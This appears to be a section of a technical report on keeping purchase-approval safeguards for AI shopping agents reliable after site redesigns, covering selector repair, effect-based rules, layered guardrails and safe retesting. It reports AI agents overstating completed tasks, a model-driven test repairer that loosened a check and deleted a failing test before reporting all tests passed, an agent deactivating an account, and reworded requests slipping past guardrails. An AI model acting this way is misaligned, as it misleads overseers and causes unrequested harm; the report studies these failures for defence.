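### Benchmarks that could host the test

To run the paired test, a developer could start from *TimeWarp*, an existing benchmark whose shop issues a confirmation code when an order goes through. She could put her safeguard between the agent and the shop, run the same purchases on all six versions of the shop, and use the codes to count the orders that went through without the safeguard asking for approval.

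*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled redesign. Its six mock websites include a marketplace, a grocery service and a rail ticket office. The release has 65 basic tasks and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one thing, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a typed date. The instructions and success conditions stay the same. The team proposes measuring sensitivity as the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on their variants, but the published results combine the two, so they don't show how much any change affects the success rate.

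The sites keep their own log of the agent's actions, including each payment. This matters because agents' reports are unreliable. In one setup, GPT-5.6 Luna reported that it had finished every task, but the log confirmed only 59%. Failing to report a completed task is a worse error for a payment safeguard. In another setup, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 tasks but never reported finishing 18 of them. If those had been real orders, a tester who relied on the agent's reports would have missed them.

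The developer would still have to adapt the benchmark. The variants change calendars, search fields, guest counters and similar controls, but none changes the payment button. She could add a second version of that button with a different label, and a third that skips the confirmation page. The sites are also in Russian, so she would have to translate any rule that matches English words.

A proxy like the one in *WAREX* would let her test smaller changes on a copy of Larkfield. It can rename a button or insert a pop-up before the page reaches the agent and the safeguard, without changing the shop's code. The shop's server would still behave as before, so the proxy can test how the safeguard handles new labels but not a changed default.

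## Repairing selectors and scripts without weakening the safeguard

If a paired test shows that a redesign has lowered recall, the developer has to repair the safeguard. For an interface rule, this usually means finding the new selector for a control that has been moved or renamed. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) identifies broken selectors as the main reason that web automation scripts stop working. Engineers have therefore built software that repairs selectors automatically. This software is designed to get a script running again, but a safeguard can run after such a repair without protecting anyone.

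### Why recorded scripts break

Many companies test their websites by recording a person's clicks and replaying them on each new version. For *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) recorded tests on early versions of eight open-source web applications, ran them on later versions and repaired whatever broke. Selectors caused 73.6% of the 1,065 breakages across 453 versions. Most of the others involved pop-ups or form values, such as a new required field. Selectors based on an element's attributes or text caused 50% of all breakages, and those based on its position caused 23%. These shares also depend on how often the recording tool used each kind, so they don't show that position is the safer choice.

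Scripts break more often on live commercial sites. For *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) turned recorded *Mind2Web* tasks into scripts, picked the longest for each of 120 websites, and ran them about 18 months after the recording. All 120 failed. In 99 of them, at least one selector was ambiguous or too specific. The team repaired the scripts, and 81.7% broke again within six months. If they broke at a constant rate, about 25% of the scripts still working would break each month, compared with about 3% of tasks in the live benchmark that decayed fastest. This comparison makes ordinary scripts look more fragile than they are, because the team chose long ones and a single broken step stops a script, even when a person could still complete the task.

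Counting selector edits would overstate how often selectors break. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) found 9,572 such edits in open-source test suites. In 580 cases from four projects, they restored the old selector and reran the test. The test failed in 449 cases and passed in the other 131, where the edit was apparently unnecessary. Some of those 131 may have passed because the old selector matched the wrong element and the test didn't detect the difference.

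Robotic process automation has the same weakness. Its software robots do office tasks, such as copying invoices between programs, by operating screens made for people. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes how these robots came to identify buttons and fields as elements instead of by screen coordinates, so they can still find a button that has only moved. A literature review, *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), cites a study that found the robots cheap to set up but costly and tedious to maintain. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 in reporting that organisations very often spend more time maintaining robots than automating further tasks. *UFO2* (2025) reports that reordered buttons or renamed menus can break the scripts silently,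 though this claim favours the competing system it proposes.

### How long selectors last

In *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022) measured how well different selectors keep working as websites change. They chose 598 buttons, links, headings and other elements that appeared in both the old and new versions of 40 popular home pages. The versions were 12 to 60 months apart, about 34 on average.

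| Way of finding the element | Elements not found correctly |
|---|---|
| Full path through the page's structure | 79% |
| Path from the nearest element with an ID | 59% |
| First choice of Selenium IDE, a recording tool | 47% |
| Robula+, which builds short paths meant to survive changes | 35% |
| Five selectors, counted as correct if any one is | 24% |
| Similo, which scores overall similarity | 12% |

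The 24% is a theoretical limit, because real software couldn't determine which of the five selectors was right. Similo, the team's own method, did best by a wide margin. But a path that no longer exists usually returns nothing, so the script stops with an error, whereas Similo always returns the most similar element unless someone sets a minimum score. Its 72 failures were therefore presumably wrong elements.

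The error rate for actual repairs could also be well above 12%, because a repair tool runs only after the old selector has failed. Suppose the developer uses Robula+ selectors and repairs them with Similo. Robula+ failed on 211 elements, and if all 72 of Similo's errors were among them, 34% of the repairs would be wrong.

Every element in the experiment still existed on the new page. If a shop has removed the old payment button, Similo should report that nothing matches, but it can't do so without a minimum score.

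### How automatic repair works

Similo's method, applied to a safeguard rule, has five steps:

1. While the rule still works, store several attributes of the button, such as its type, ID, label, nearby text and position.
2. On the new page, list every visible element as a candidate.
3. Compare each candidate's attributes with the stored ones, and score each attribute from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
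4. Multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.
5. Attach the rule to the candidate with the highest total.

For candidate *c*, the total is

*S*(*c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ(*c*)

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity of attribute *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Nass and colleagues used 14 attributes. They gave a weight of 1.5 to the five they expected to change least, including the ID and the visible text, and 0.5 to the rest.

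*Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a tool that keeps a list of acceptable identifiers and labels for each control, such as "Add to Bag" and "Add to cart". When a stored selector fails, the tool looks for another match from the list and marks the step as failed if there is none. *Guiding ChatGPT to Fix Web UI Tests via Explanation-Consistency Checking* (2023) uses a language model to choose the match and explain the choice, then checks the explanation for inconsistencies, but the model can still give a consistent explanation for choosing the wrong button.

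### When the rule attaches to the wrong button

Suppose Larkfield redesigns its payment page and changes the title to "Checkout", so the rule about pages titled "Your order" no longer covers it. The old "Place order" button has been replaced by "Save order", which keeps the basket for later and has the same ID. A new button next to it, "Pay now", charges the card. The repair software compares both buttons with its stored record of "Place order", using four of Similo's attributes and their weights. The similarity values are illustrative.

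| Attribute | Weight | "Save order" | "Pay now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of element | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ID | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Visible text | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Position | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted total, out of 5 | | 4.63 | 2.32 |

The software attaches the rule to "Save order". From then on, the agent asks permission to save a basket and pays without asking.

Every test may still pass when a repaired selector matches the wrong button. If the test script and the safeguard both use that selector to find the purchase button, the script proposes a click on "Save order", the safeguard asks for confirmation, and the script records a caught purchase. Measured recall is then 100%, even though the safeguard catches no real purchases made through this page.

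A minimum score wouldn't prevent this error, because 4.63 out of 5 is a very good match. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up wouldn't prevent it either, though it would help when the scores are closer. Nass and colleagues describe such a case on AliExpress, where the link "Home & Garden" had become "Home". In a simplified version with four attributes, "Home Improvement" scored 3.21 and the correct link 3.12. But at Larkfield the score is high because the buttons look alike, and it doesn't measure what either button does.

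In an ordinary test, a wrong match often causes a failure later in the script, but a safeguard rule has no later step that would reveal the error. Hammoudi gives the example of a test script that selects the third element of a form, the option "Male". When the form loses its first field, the script selects "Female" instead, then breaks a few steps later when an expected warning does not appear.

Repair software also looks for one new element to replace each old one, so even a correct match for "Place order" would leave the "Buy now" buttons on the product pages uncovered. A page can also contain two copies of the same button, such as one for phones and one for larger screens. Zhang and colleagues found that such duplicates led scripts to the wrong copy. A rule attached to one copy could also miss a click on the other.

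### When a language model makes the repair

A language model can rewrite the rule, the script or the tests, which gives it more ways to produce a passing result. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) analysed 300 reports from a prototype that wrote and repaired interface tests for a business application over 126 days. In one repair, the system replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with a check that accepted almost any value. In another, after repeated failures, it deleted the failing test and reported that all remaining tests had passed. These are individual incidents in one prototype, so they don't show how often such repairs happen. Lee concludes that a person should approve any change to what a test checks or which tests run.

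A wrong repair can pass the tests even when they are intact. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens after software updates, using 73 tasks built on documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In each task, a program met a requirement under the old version, and the repaired program had to meet the same requirement under the new one. One change made Python's `sum()` more accurate, so totals could stop matching those already in a company's ledger. The change causes no error, and many everyday sums stay the same.

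In the main experiments, a repair meant choosing among documented pieces of code, so the team could run every possible repair for 52 tasks and judge each one with hidden inputs. The team then counted how many wrong repairs would have passed various pre-release checks.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one written from the release note to exercise the change | 6.5% |
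| Typical inputs and up to three that a separate model wrote from the release note | 7.0% |
| As above, but without those the model marked as no longer binding | 15.7% |

Typical inputs blocked 1% of correct repairs, and none of the additions blocked more than that. The last row shows why it is risky to let a model decide which old results still matter. The model tended to discard the inputs that revealed the change.

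The 41% figure depends on the set of possible repairs. It fell to 28% with a larger set, mainly because most of the extra wrong repairs failed visibly. The same team wrote both the release-note inputs and the hidden inputs, although the separate model, which never saw the hidden inputs, did nearly as well. When the team deliberately added wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs, 17% still passed the check with the release-note input.

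In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. The release-note input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model. GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly, so its figures are uncertain, but a better model's rare mistakes may be harder to catch. The models' own tests were a poor substitute because the models often predicted the wrong output. These tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's.

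The experiments did not involve web pages or safeguards. The closest case comes from the same team's earlier work on six API tasks. The task required the program to log in again, but three repairs instead reused an old access token that the test server happened to accept. All three completed the request, returned all the expected fields, and passed a check for successful replies, despite skipping a security step.

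The developer's typical inputs are the 500 March cases. None of them contains "Pay now", so a repaired rule could pass them all and still miss every purchase made with "Pay now".

### A repair procedure

The developer can let software propose repairs and still control which ones take effect:

1. When a rule's control disappears or changes, suspend purchases at that shop, or have the agent ask before every click on the affected pages. A rule that can't find its button shouldn't count as a rule with nothing to stop.
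2. Let the software propose a repair. Save the old rule, the candidates and their scores, and run the old rule on the new page to check that it needs repairing at all.
3. Test the proposal on the old harmful and harmless cases. Add at least one of each for every relevant difference in the page comparison or changelog. Find the buttons in these cases independently of the repaired rule, and keep the cases where the repair software can't edit them.
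4. On a copy of the shop, approve the actions that the safeguard stops and check the order list. Also carry out the actions it allows, since any that produce an order are misses.
5. Have a person review every repaired rule that guards an irreversible action. The reviewer should see the old and new pages, what each button did, and any case that someone removed or changed.
6. Update the record with the new captures, the text of the rule, the results and the reviewer's name. Then lift the restriction.

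The total number of cases should be reported beside the pass rate, because deleting a failing case raises the rate. A case may also look obsolete when it isn't. For example, a site may remove its "Place order" button but still let customers buy with a saved card. The case then needs to point to the new button, and the correct behavior is still for the agent to ask before buying.

In the Larkfield example, the fourth step shows that the rule is on the wrong button. The safeguard stops "Save order", but no order appears when the tester approves the click. The order appears after the agent clicks "Pay now", which the safeguard allows. The developer moves the rule to "Pay now" and lets the agent save baskets without approval again.

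Reviewing proposed repairs probably takes less time than writing them by hand. If 20 such rules a month need repair across all her shops and each review takes 15 minutes, she spends five hours a month on reviews. She can let the software repair scripts without review if they only read prices or search for products, provided the safeguard still checks every click they make. If the reviews fall behind, purchases at the affected shops should stay suspended. A long queue is a reason to replace some selectors with effect rules, but not to skip reviews.

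## Choosing between rules about the interface and rules about the effect

A selector rule needs repairing because it names something Larkfield can change. The developer could instead write an effect rule, such as "ask before spending money", and let other software work out which clicks and calls it covers. An effect rule should outlast one that names a button or an endpoint, because a redesign doesn't change what counts as spending money. But the other software still depends on the interface to identify which clicks and calls spend money.

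### The case for each kind

Interface rules are exact, easy to audit and take little compute. A rule that matches `POST /v1/orders` gives the same result for the same call every time, and anyone can check afterwards whether a call went to that address. Text on a web page may mislead a language model that reads it, but it can't change the rule's result. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating an agent's model as untrusted and enforcing limits from outside it, because attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that depend on a model's judgement. A safeguard that is a language model has the same weakness.

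Effect rules still work after parts of an interface are renamed, and they can cover ways of buying that the developer never thought of. Another argument for them is that a harmful action can look exactly like a harmless one, as Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust*. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may both type `kubectl get secret`, which reads stored credentials from a Kubernetes system. A rule that checks only the text of the command must treat both uses the same.

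A language model that receives only the same text can't distinguish them either. It needs further information, such as the user's task.

### Models that predict what an action will do

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, built a guardrail that predicts consequences before the agent acts:

1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates.
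2. Before each action, a language model receives the page's accessibility tree, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, and the agent's plan and recent steps.
3. It describes what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any harm that nobody can undo.
4. It lists the policies that this outcome would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
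5. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

With an agent running GPT-4o, the guardrail raised policy compliance from 87.0% to 99.0% of tasks on OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for desktop agents. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A language model judged compliance, so these figures include its errors. On individual steps from WASP, the guardrail's labels were 90.6% accurate with 4.5% false alarms, compared with 89.5% and 5.2% for HarmonyGuard, which assesses the current state without predicting what follows. Prediction may therefore add little when judging individual steps. The accuracy and false-alarm rates don't show what share of risky steps the guardrail missed.

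Results were much weaker when the danger depended on details of the user's files and settings. For the benchmark *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 proposed actions and had people label each one as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with 79.9% of the labels. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but about only half of the 58 from tasks whose environment the team had altered.

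Those altered tasks resemble drift because the user's instruction stayed the same while the consequences of a shortcut changed. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser. The team added history entries from other sites, so the shortcut of clearing all history would also delete data the user wanted to keep.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also put the guardrail in front of a working agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 45 such tasks. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

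The results probably differ from those in *SAFEPRED* because the hazards differ. A planted instruction often conflicts with the user's request, so a model can recognise it from the text. To recognise an overbroad deletion, the model has to know exactly what the action will delete. A payment safeguard has to handle both situations, because a button labelled "Buy now" makes its effect clear, while one labelled "Continue" may not.

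OpenAI and Anthropic define their agents' confirmation steps by an action's effect rather than by particular buttons, so those steps depend on similar inferences. OpenAI's high confirmation scores for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how the model would behave on a redesigned checkout, so the developer still needs her own paired test.

It also matters whether the agent's own model or a separate classifier decides when to ask. If the agent's model decides, a misunderstanding of a button affects both the click and the decision to ask about it. A separate classifier can also be wrong, but it won't necessarily make the same mistake.

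### Translating every route into one effect

An effect rule doesn't have to rely on a language model's prediction. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose converting each click, command, API call, script or MCP call into a standard record of its effect. The record has ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. For Larkfield, a simplified version might be:

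```
operation: buy
resource:  kettle
recipient: Larkfield
amount:    £38
```

The rule "ask if the operation is buy" then applies to the website and the API alike. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The developer starts from each effect, such as charging a card, and works backwards to list every button, command, endpoint and tool that can cause it.
2. For each route, she writes an adapter, a piece of software that translates the action into the record. The adapter has to fill in any default before the safeguard decides.
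3. The safeguard checks the record against the policy, which is the same for every route.
4. If the policy allows the action, the safeguard issues a single-use ticket for that route and the current state of the account.
5. Immediately before the effect, another check translates the action again and compares it with the ticket. If the route or the state has changed, the action stops.
6. The system that carries out the action returns a receipt. If the receipt is missing, the software records the outcome as unknown, so the agent shouldn't assume that the purchase failed and buy again.

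Zhu and Wang compared versions of this design on 1,732 synthetic scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 33.3% of them, a shared policy applied to the effect record in 83.1%, and the full procedure in 100%. Of the shared policy's 292 errors, 96 occurred when the agent switched routes after approval, 96 when the account changed after approval, and 100 when permitted steps combined into a forbidden disclosure.

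These percentages depend on the mix of scenarios, which the team designed around the faults that the procedure addresses. The 100% therefore shows that the software implements its design, but doesn't estimate its recall on a real shop. The comparison also credits effect rules with something an interface rule could do. The full procedure refuses any route that isn't on its list, so it would stop "Buy now" without determining its effect, as would a list of permitted buttons.

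The adapters in this design can go out of date. Suppose the adapter for `POST /v1/drafts` records a call without `submit` as "save a draft". After Larkfield changes the default, the adapter still records the call that way, the policy still allows it, and the shop charges the card. Zhu and Wang assume that every adapter matches what the system really does, and require the developer to register a route again whenever its handler, endpoint or tool changes, which she can do only if she learns of the change. Maintenance moves from the rule to the adapter, but one repaired adapter serves every policy that uses it.

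The adapter has to send `submit: false` to Larkfield as well as write it in its own record. Otherwise, Larkfield will apply its new default.

The policy's wording can also go out of date. Suppose Larkfield launches a membership that costs £8 a month after a free first month. An adapter may record the cost of joining as zero, and the agent may then join without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable policy as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the developer must specify whether "spending money" includes future charges, store credit and loyalty points.

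### Checking where the charge happens

The developer can avoid much of this inference by placing the check at a point that every purchase has to pass. This follows a long-standing principle in computer security called complete mediation, which requires every request for a protected resource to be checked. Zhu and Wang's procedure applies the principle by placing its final check next to the system that carries out the action.

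Only Larkfield could install such a check on its own servers. It might hold every order from an agent as pending until the customer approves it. If the agent has its own card, a payment provider could do something similar from outside the shop by asking the customer to approve each charge. "Buy now", the new checkout endpoint and the changed default all lead to a charge on that card, so each would trigger an approval request without anyone having to predict what a button does.

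Such a check can miss a wrong purchase because the provider may know the shop and the amount but not the contents of the basket. A customer expecting a £38 kettle might approve £38 of something else. The check doesn't stop the agent from deleting an address or sending a message, and it fails if the agent can use another saved card or store credit. An approval for the first payment of a subscription may also cover later payments. The provider can also change its rules, for example by no longer asking about small charges, so the developer has to record and retest this layer like any other.

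### How hand-written rules compared with model judges

The most direct numerical comparison of the two approaches comes from Yang, an independent researcher who tested his own system. The system combines hand-written rules with a language-model judge, and each part can allow an action, allow it with a warning, send it for review or block it. The main test used 189 actions, including shell, cloud and database actions, that differed from those the rules were written for. To give the rules a fair chance, he wrote extra cloud rules using separate development data.

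| Safeguard | Exactly right verdicts | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 rules | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| With the additional pack | 56.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 83.6% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 85.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

"Missed" here includes actions that went ahead with a warning, and "interrupted" includes harmless actions that only received one.

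Yang's percentages imply that the additional rules cut the number of missed dangerous actions by more than a third, from 46 to 29 out of 87. Yang emphasises that accuracy rose only from 48% to 56%, but accuracy counts a warning in place of a block as an error, just like letting the action through unnoticed.

He also claims that the pack gained nothing on threats that depend on intent. That is true for three categories, including databases, but the pack improved on two others that his results label the same way, from 52% to 65% on network traffic and from 36% to 48% on automated software deployment. He wrote the rules himself, and his argument for needing a judge is stronger if they fail, but the judges' lead is too large for this alone to explain.

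The order reversed on a set of 630 more familiar actions, where the original rules gave the right verdict 95.4% of the time and the best judge 91.0%. Yang had patched the rules since their first release, so they may be partly fitted to that set. The two tests suggest that rules do well on the actions they were written for, but that judges do better than rules on unfamiliar ones. A redesign makes familiar actions unfamiliar, which favours effect rules, though neither test included web pages or changed an interface while keeping the effect the same.

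Judges cost more to run, so it is tempting to save their decisions and reuse them. Reusing the verdict from the most similar past action gave the right answer only about 58% of the time on 98 intent-dependent cases. At Larkfield, a saved verdict that the draft call is harmless would still apply after the call's default changed. Yang also lets the judge's decisions become new fixed rules, which cut the share of actions needing a judge from 50% to 44% in a simulation. A shop would have to maintain each of these as another interface rule.

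### The Larkfield changes under each design

The table assumes that the agent goes ahead when none of the four interface rules matches, that the adapter design refuses unlisted routes, and that the provider asks about every charge to the agent's only card.

| Change at Larkfield | Four interface rules | Model predicting the effect | Adapters and an effect policy | Check at the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
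| "Buy now" on product pages | Miss | Probably asks | Refuses until someone adds the button | Asks |
| Basket page renamed "Your order" | False alarms | Probably no false alarm | No false alarm if the adapter goes by the button's destination | No false alarm |
| New `POST /v2/checkout` | Miss | Probably asks | Refuses until someone adds the endpoint | Asks |
| New `place_at` field | Miss | Asks if it receives the new schema and understands the field | Miss if the adapter ignores unknown fields | Asks on the day of the charge |
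| `submit` defaults to true, published | Miss | Asks if it receives the new schema | Miss, unless the adapter sends `submit: false` or someone updates it | Asks, if the call causes a charge |
| `submit` defaults to true, unpublished | Miss | Miss | Miss, unless the adapter sends `submit: false` | Asks, if the call causes a charge |

Where the adapter sends `submit: false`, there is no purchase to miss, because the call saves a draft as the customer intended.

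The entries for the predicting model are judgements about what a capable model would do, and they depend on what information the developer gives the model. A model that receives only the call, without the current schema, will predict no better when a default is published than when it is unpublished.

Effect rules therefore work better than interface rules on new buttons and endpoints, whose names still reveal their purpose. They lose most of this advantage when a change is silent, such as the changed repository default in GitHub's MCP server.

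### When layers help and when they fail together

The developer can run both kinds of rule and have the agent ask for approval when either one flags a purchase. How much this helps depends on how often both rules miss the same purchases.

In an invented example of the paired test on the redesign, 30 of 100 purchases use "Buy now". The four interface rules catch only the other 70. The language model catches 63 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 "Buy now" purchases, for a total of 78. Together, the two safeguards catch 85 purchases and miss 15. Multiplying their separate miss rates, 30% and 22%, would have predicted only about 7 misses, which is too low because both safeguards do worst on "Buy now" purchases.

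Suppose the new default also turns 20 draft calls into purchases. Neither layer detects them, so combined recall falls to 85 of 120, or 71%. Adding a second language model that reads the same outdated description would probably not help. A check on the card charge would help, because it uses information that the other layers lack.

Layering also adds false alarms. If the interface rules interrupt 4% of harmless actions and the model interrupts 7%, the combination interrupts between 7% and 11%, depending on the overlap. On the 630 familiar actions in Yang's study, though, letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 add objections when it was confident cut the rules' misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. This was the best result among several models, and Yang set the confidence threshold by hand. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, layering scored about 78%, below the judge's 85% alone, because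 the judge could add objections but couldn't withdraw the rules' many false ones.

For irreversible payments, the developer may reasonably accept that loss of accuracy to reduce misses. If either layer flags a payment, the other layer's approval shouldn't override the flag. She should also run the model when no interface rule matches, because that is when it is most useful.

Layers can also help at different stages of a task. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's agent CUGA, which compares the user's request with forbidden intentions before it starts. Later, it scans the code it has written and pauses for approval if the code calls a listed tool. In a demonstration, the early check blocked a request to delete every customer contact. The team then simulated a reworded request that got past this check, and the later check paused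 the agent before it deleted a database. This shows that the layers can complement each other, but the study didn't measure how often they do, and the gains it reports are in task success.

The later check is an interface rule. If a tool's owner renamed the deletion tool, a reworded request could pass both checks. Other changes can defeat several layers at once:

- **Shared information:** every layer relies on the same outdated description, adapter or default.
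- **An uncovered route:** the agent runs a script that sends requests without passing through the safeguard.
- **A gap in the policy:** no layer treats the free trial as spending money.
- **The same tired person:** every layer ends in a question, and the user approves them all without reading.

The developer can use disagreements between the layers to find drift. If the effect rule stops a purchase that no interface rule matched, the agent has probably found a new way to buy. If an interface rule stops an action that the model classifies as harmless, a label may have moved, as it did on the basket page. Either should prompt her to look at the page and retest the affected cases. Both layers allow the call affected by the changed default, so she still needs the test calls for `submit` to detect that change.

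## Retesting on production services without causing harm

A test call on the live shop reveals the changed default for `submit`, but it also charges a card. Testing on a copy of the shop avoids the charge, but the copy won't have the new default unless someone has updated it. Most ways of retesting involve a similar trade-off, and the table lists them roughly from the safest to the most realistic.

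| Method | What it can verify | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the site | Whether the safeguard stops purchases on a known design | Anything the shop has changed since someone built the replica |
| Provider's test mode | How the API's test system handles fields and defaults | Live pages, and differences between the test and live systems |
| Dry-run call | How the live server interprets a call | Everything after the point where the dry run stops |
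| Passive scoring of real traffic | Recall on the routes and pages that customers get | Routes that no customer has taken yet |
| Dedicated test account | Live pages up to the payment, from a known starting state | The payment, and pages that only other accounts get |
| Live run with the final request blocked | The whole route, and the contents of the final request | What the server would have done with the request |
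| Small reversible order | What the shop does with a real request | Larger orders, and effects that a cancellation doesn't undo |

### Tests that place no extra orders

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber, with all prices and dates fixed, and 112 tasks to run on them. Its software scores a purchase or booking by comparing the site's stored data before and after the run. On a replica like this, the developer can carry out every action her safeguard allows and count the resulting orders. She can also create conditions she couldn't create on a live site, such as a failed booking or a page without accessibility labels.

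Garg and colleagues removed logins and bot detection, so their replicas are easier to use than the real sites. A replica's server also does only what its builders programmed. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a quicker way to build one, in which an AI model writes a working clone of a site from screenshots, along with a script that resets it. The developer could clone Larkfield this way after each redesign, but screenshots don't show what the shop does when `submit` is missing.

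A test mode is a separate version of a real API in which no money moves. If Larkfield offered one, the developer could send the three `submit` calls with a made-up card number and check the resulting orders. The results would apply to the live shop only if both systems ran the same release with the same settings. A difference between the two would still be a useful warning that the new default might soon reach customers. A payment company's test mode wouldn't help her, since only Larkfield can connect its shop to that test mode.

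In a dry run, the live server checks a call and reports what it would do, without doing it. If Larkfield accepts a field called `dry_run`, a draft call without `submit` might return "would place an order and charge £38", which reveals the new default without a purchase. But a server may ignore a field it doesn't recognise, as the older Azure release did with its network option. If Larkfield ignored `dry_run`, it would place the order. The developer should first try `dry_run` on a call that would do little harm if carried out, such as a draft with `submit` set to false, and check that no draft appears.

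She can also score the safeguard on purchases that customers make anyway. Her software records each action, the safeguard's decision and any order that follows, and counts a miss whenever an order goes through without the safeguard asking the customer first. This adds no purchases and covers page variants that her own accounts never get. She can run a repaired safeguard silently beside the old one and compare their decisions. But by the time she finds a miss, a customer has paid. And when a customer answers no, she can't tell whether the click would have placed an order, so she can't always recognise a false alarm. Customers also have to agree to the recording.

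*RealClawBench* (2026) turns logged sessions from OpenClaw users into repeatable tests. It screens out private information, rebuilds the files each user was working on and adds a program that scores the result. A later period of logs gave 34 new cases, so a test set built this way can be updated as users' requests change. However, tasks that depend on private services, credentials or unstable outside resources are more likely to be left out or lose detail, and a purchase at a live shop can depend on all three.

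### Test accounts and starting states

Changes made to a live site in one test run carry over to later runs. If an agent turns off marketing emails in one run, the next run starts with them already off. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark of 200 security and privacy tasks on 28 live websites, dealt with this problem. The tasks include rejecting cookies and ending old login sessions, and the agents used accounts that the team had created for testing.

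Because creating a new account for every run would have taken too much work, a person recorded the clicks needed to log in and change each setting. Before each run, a script repeats the clicks, skips any setting already in the required state, and checks the result. For on/off settings, the team tested the same instruction from both starting states.

Success often depended on the starting state. Of 62 tasks tested from two starting states, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded from both on 22, only from "on" on 19, and only from "off" on 8. Most of these tasks involved turning something off, so the model was often changing settings that were already right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, succeeded from both states on 47. For the shopping agent, the starting state includes the basket, saved cards and addresses, so a kettle left in the basket by an earlier run could turn a £2 test order into a £40 one.

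The setup scripts also need maintenance. During the experiments, the games shop Steam renamed a menu entry from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing". Ramesh and colleagues report that recording and testing a new script takes about two minutes. However, a failed script can go unnoticed, so the developer should check the basket and the saved cards before each run.

A test account limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't prevent it. When asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account. Gemma 3 27B went through every step before payment for a Hugging Face subscription.

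One safe run is also weak evidence. The team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 98 tasks three times each, and it completed 90% of them at least once but only 51% every time. The team chose the 98 tasks to include every one that had failed on the first attempt, so an ordinary sample would look more consistent. The team counted a task as completed if the agent did the right things on the page, and didn't check whether the new setting took effect.

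### Blocking the final request

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, went closer to real purchases. In April 2026, they published 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, including orders, bookings and job applications. The agent uses the real site, and software stops the last step:

1. A person completes the task and identifies the request that would make it final, such as the one that places the order.
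2. The team writes a pattern for this request, made up of its web address, its method (such as `POST`) and the fields it must contain.
3. While the agent works, software attached to the browser compares every outgoing request with the pattern.
4. If a request matches, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. All other requests go through.
5. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's, and passes or fails the run.

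The judge also receives screenshots, network traffic and the agent's messages. The agent may take a different route from the person, as long as it reaches an equivalent result. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

Of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Several of these models now have successors, which may do better.

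TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard uses a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms and reports separately whether the final request matched the pattern and whether its contents were right. In its one entry, 63 runs sent a matching request but only 24 sent the right contents. The others may have ordered the wrong product or given the wrong address. The result can't be used to rank models because the leaderboard lists it under `openrouter-owl-alpha`, while the news log in TIGER-Lab's *clawbench-eval* (2026) lists the same figures under GLM-5.1. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* (2026) project page, scoring became more lenient on 20 May, so later results may not be comparable.

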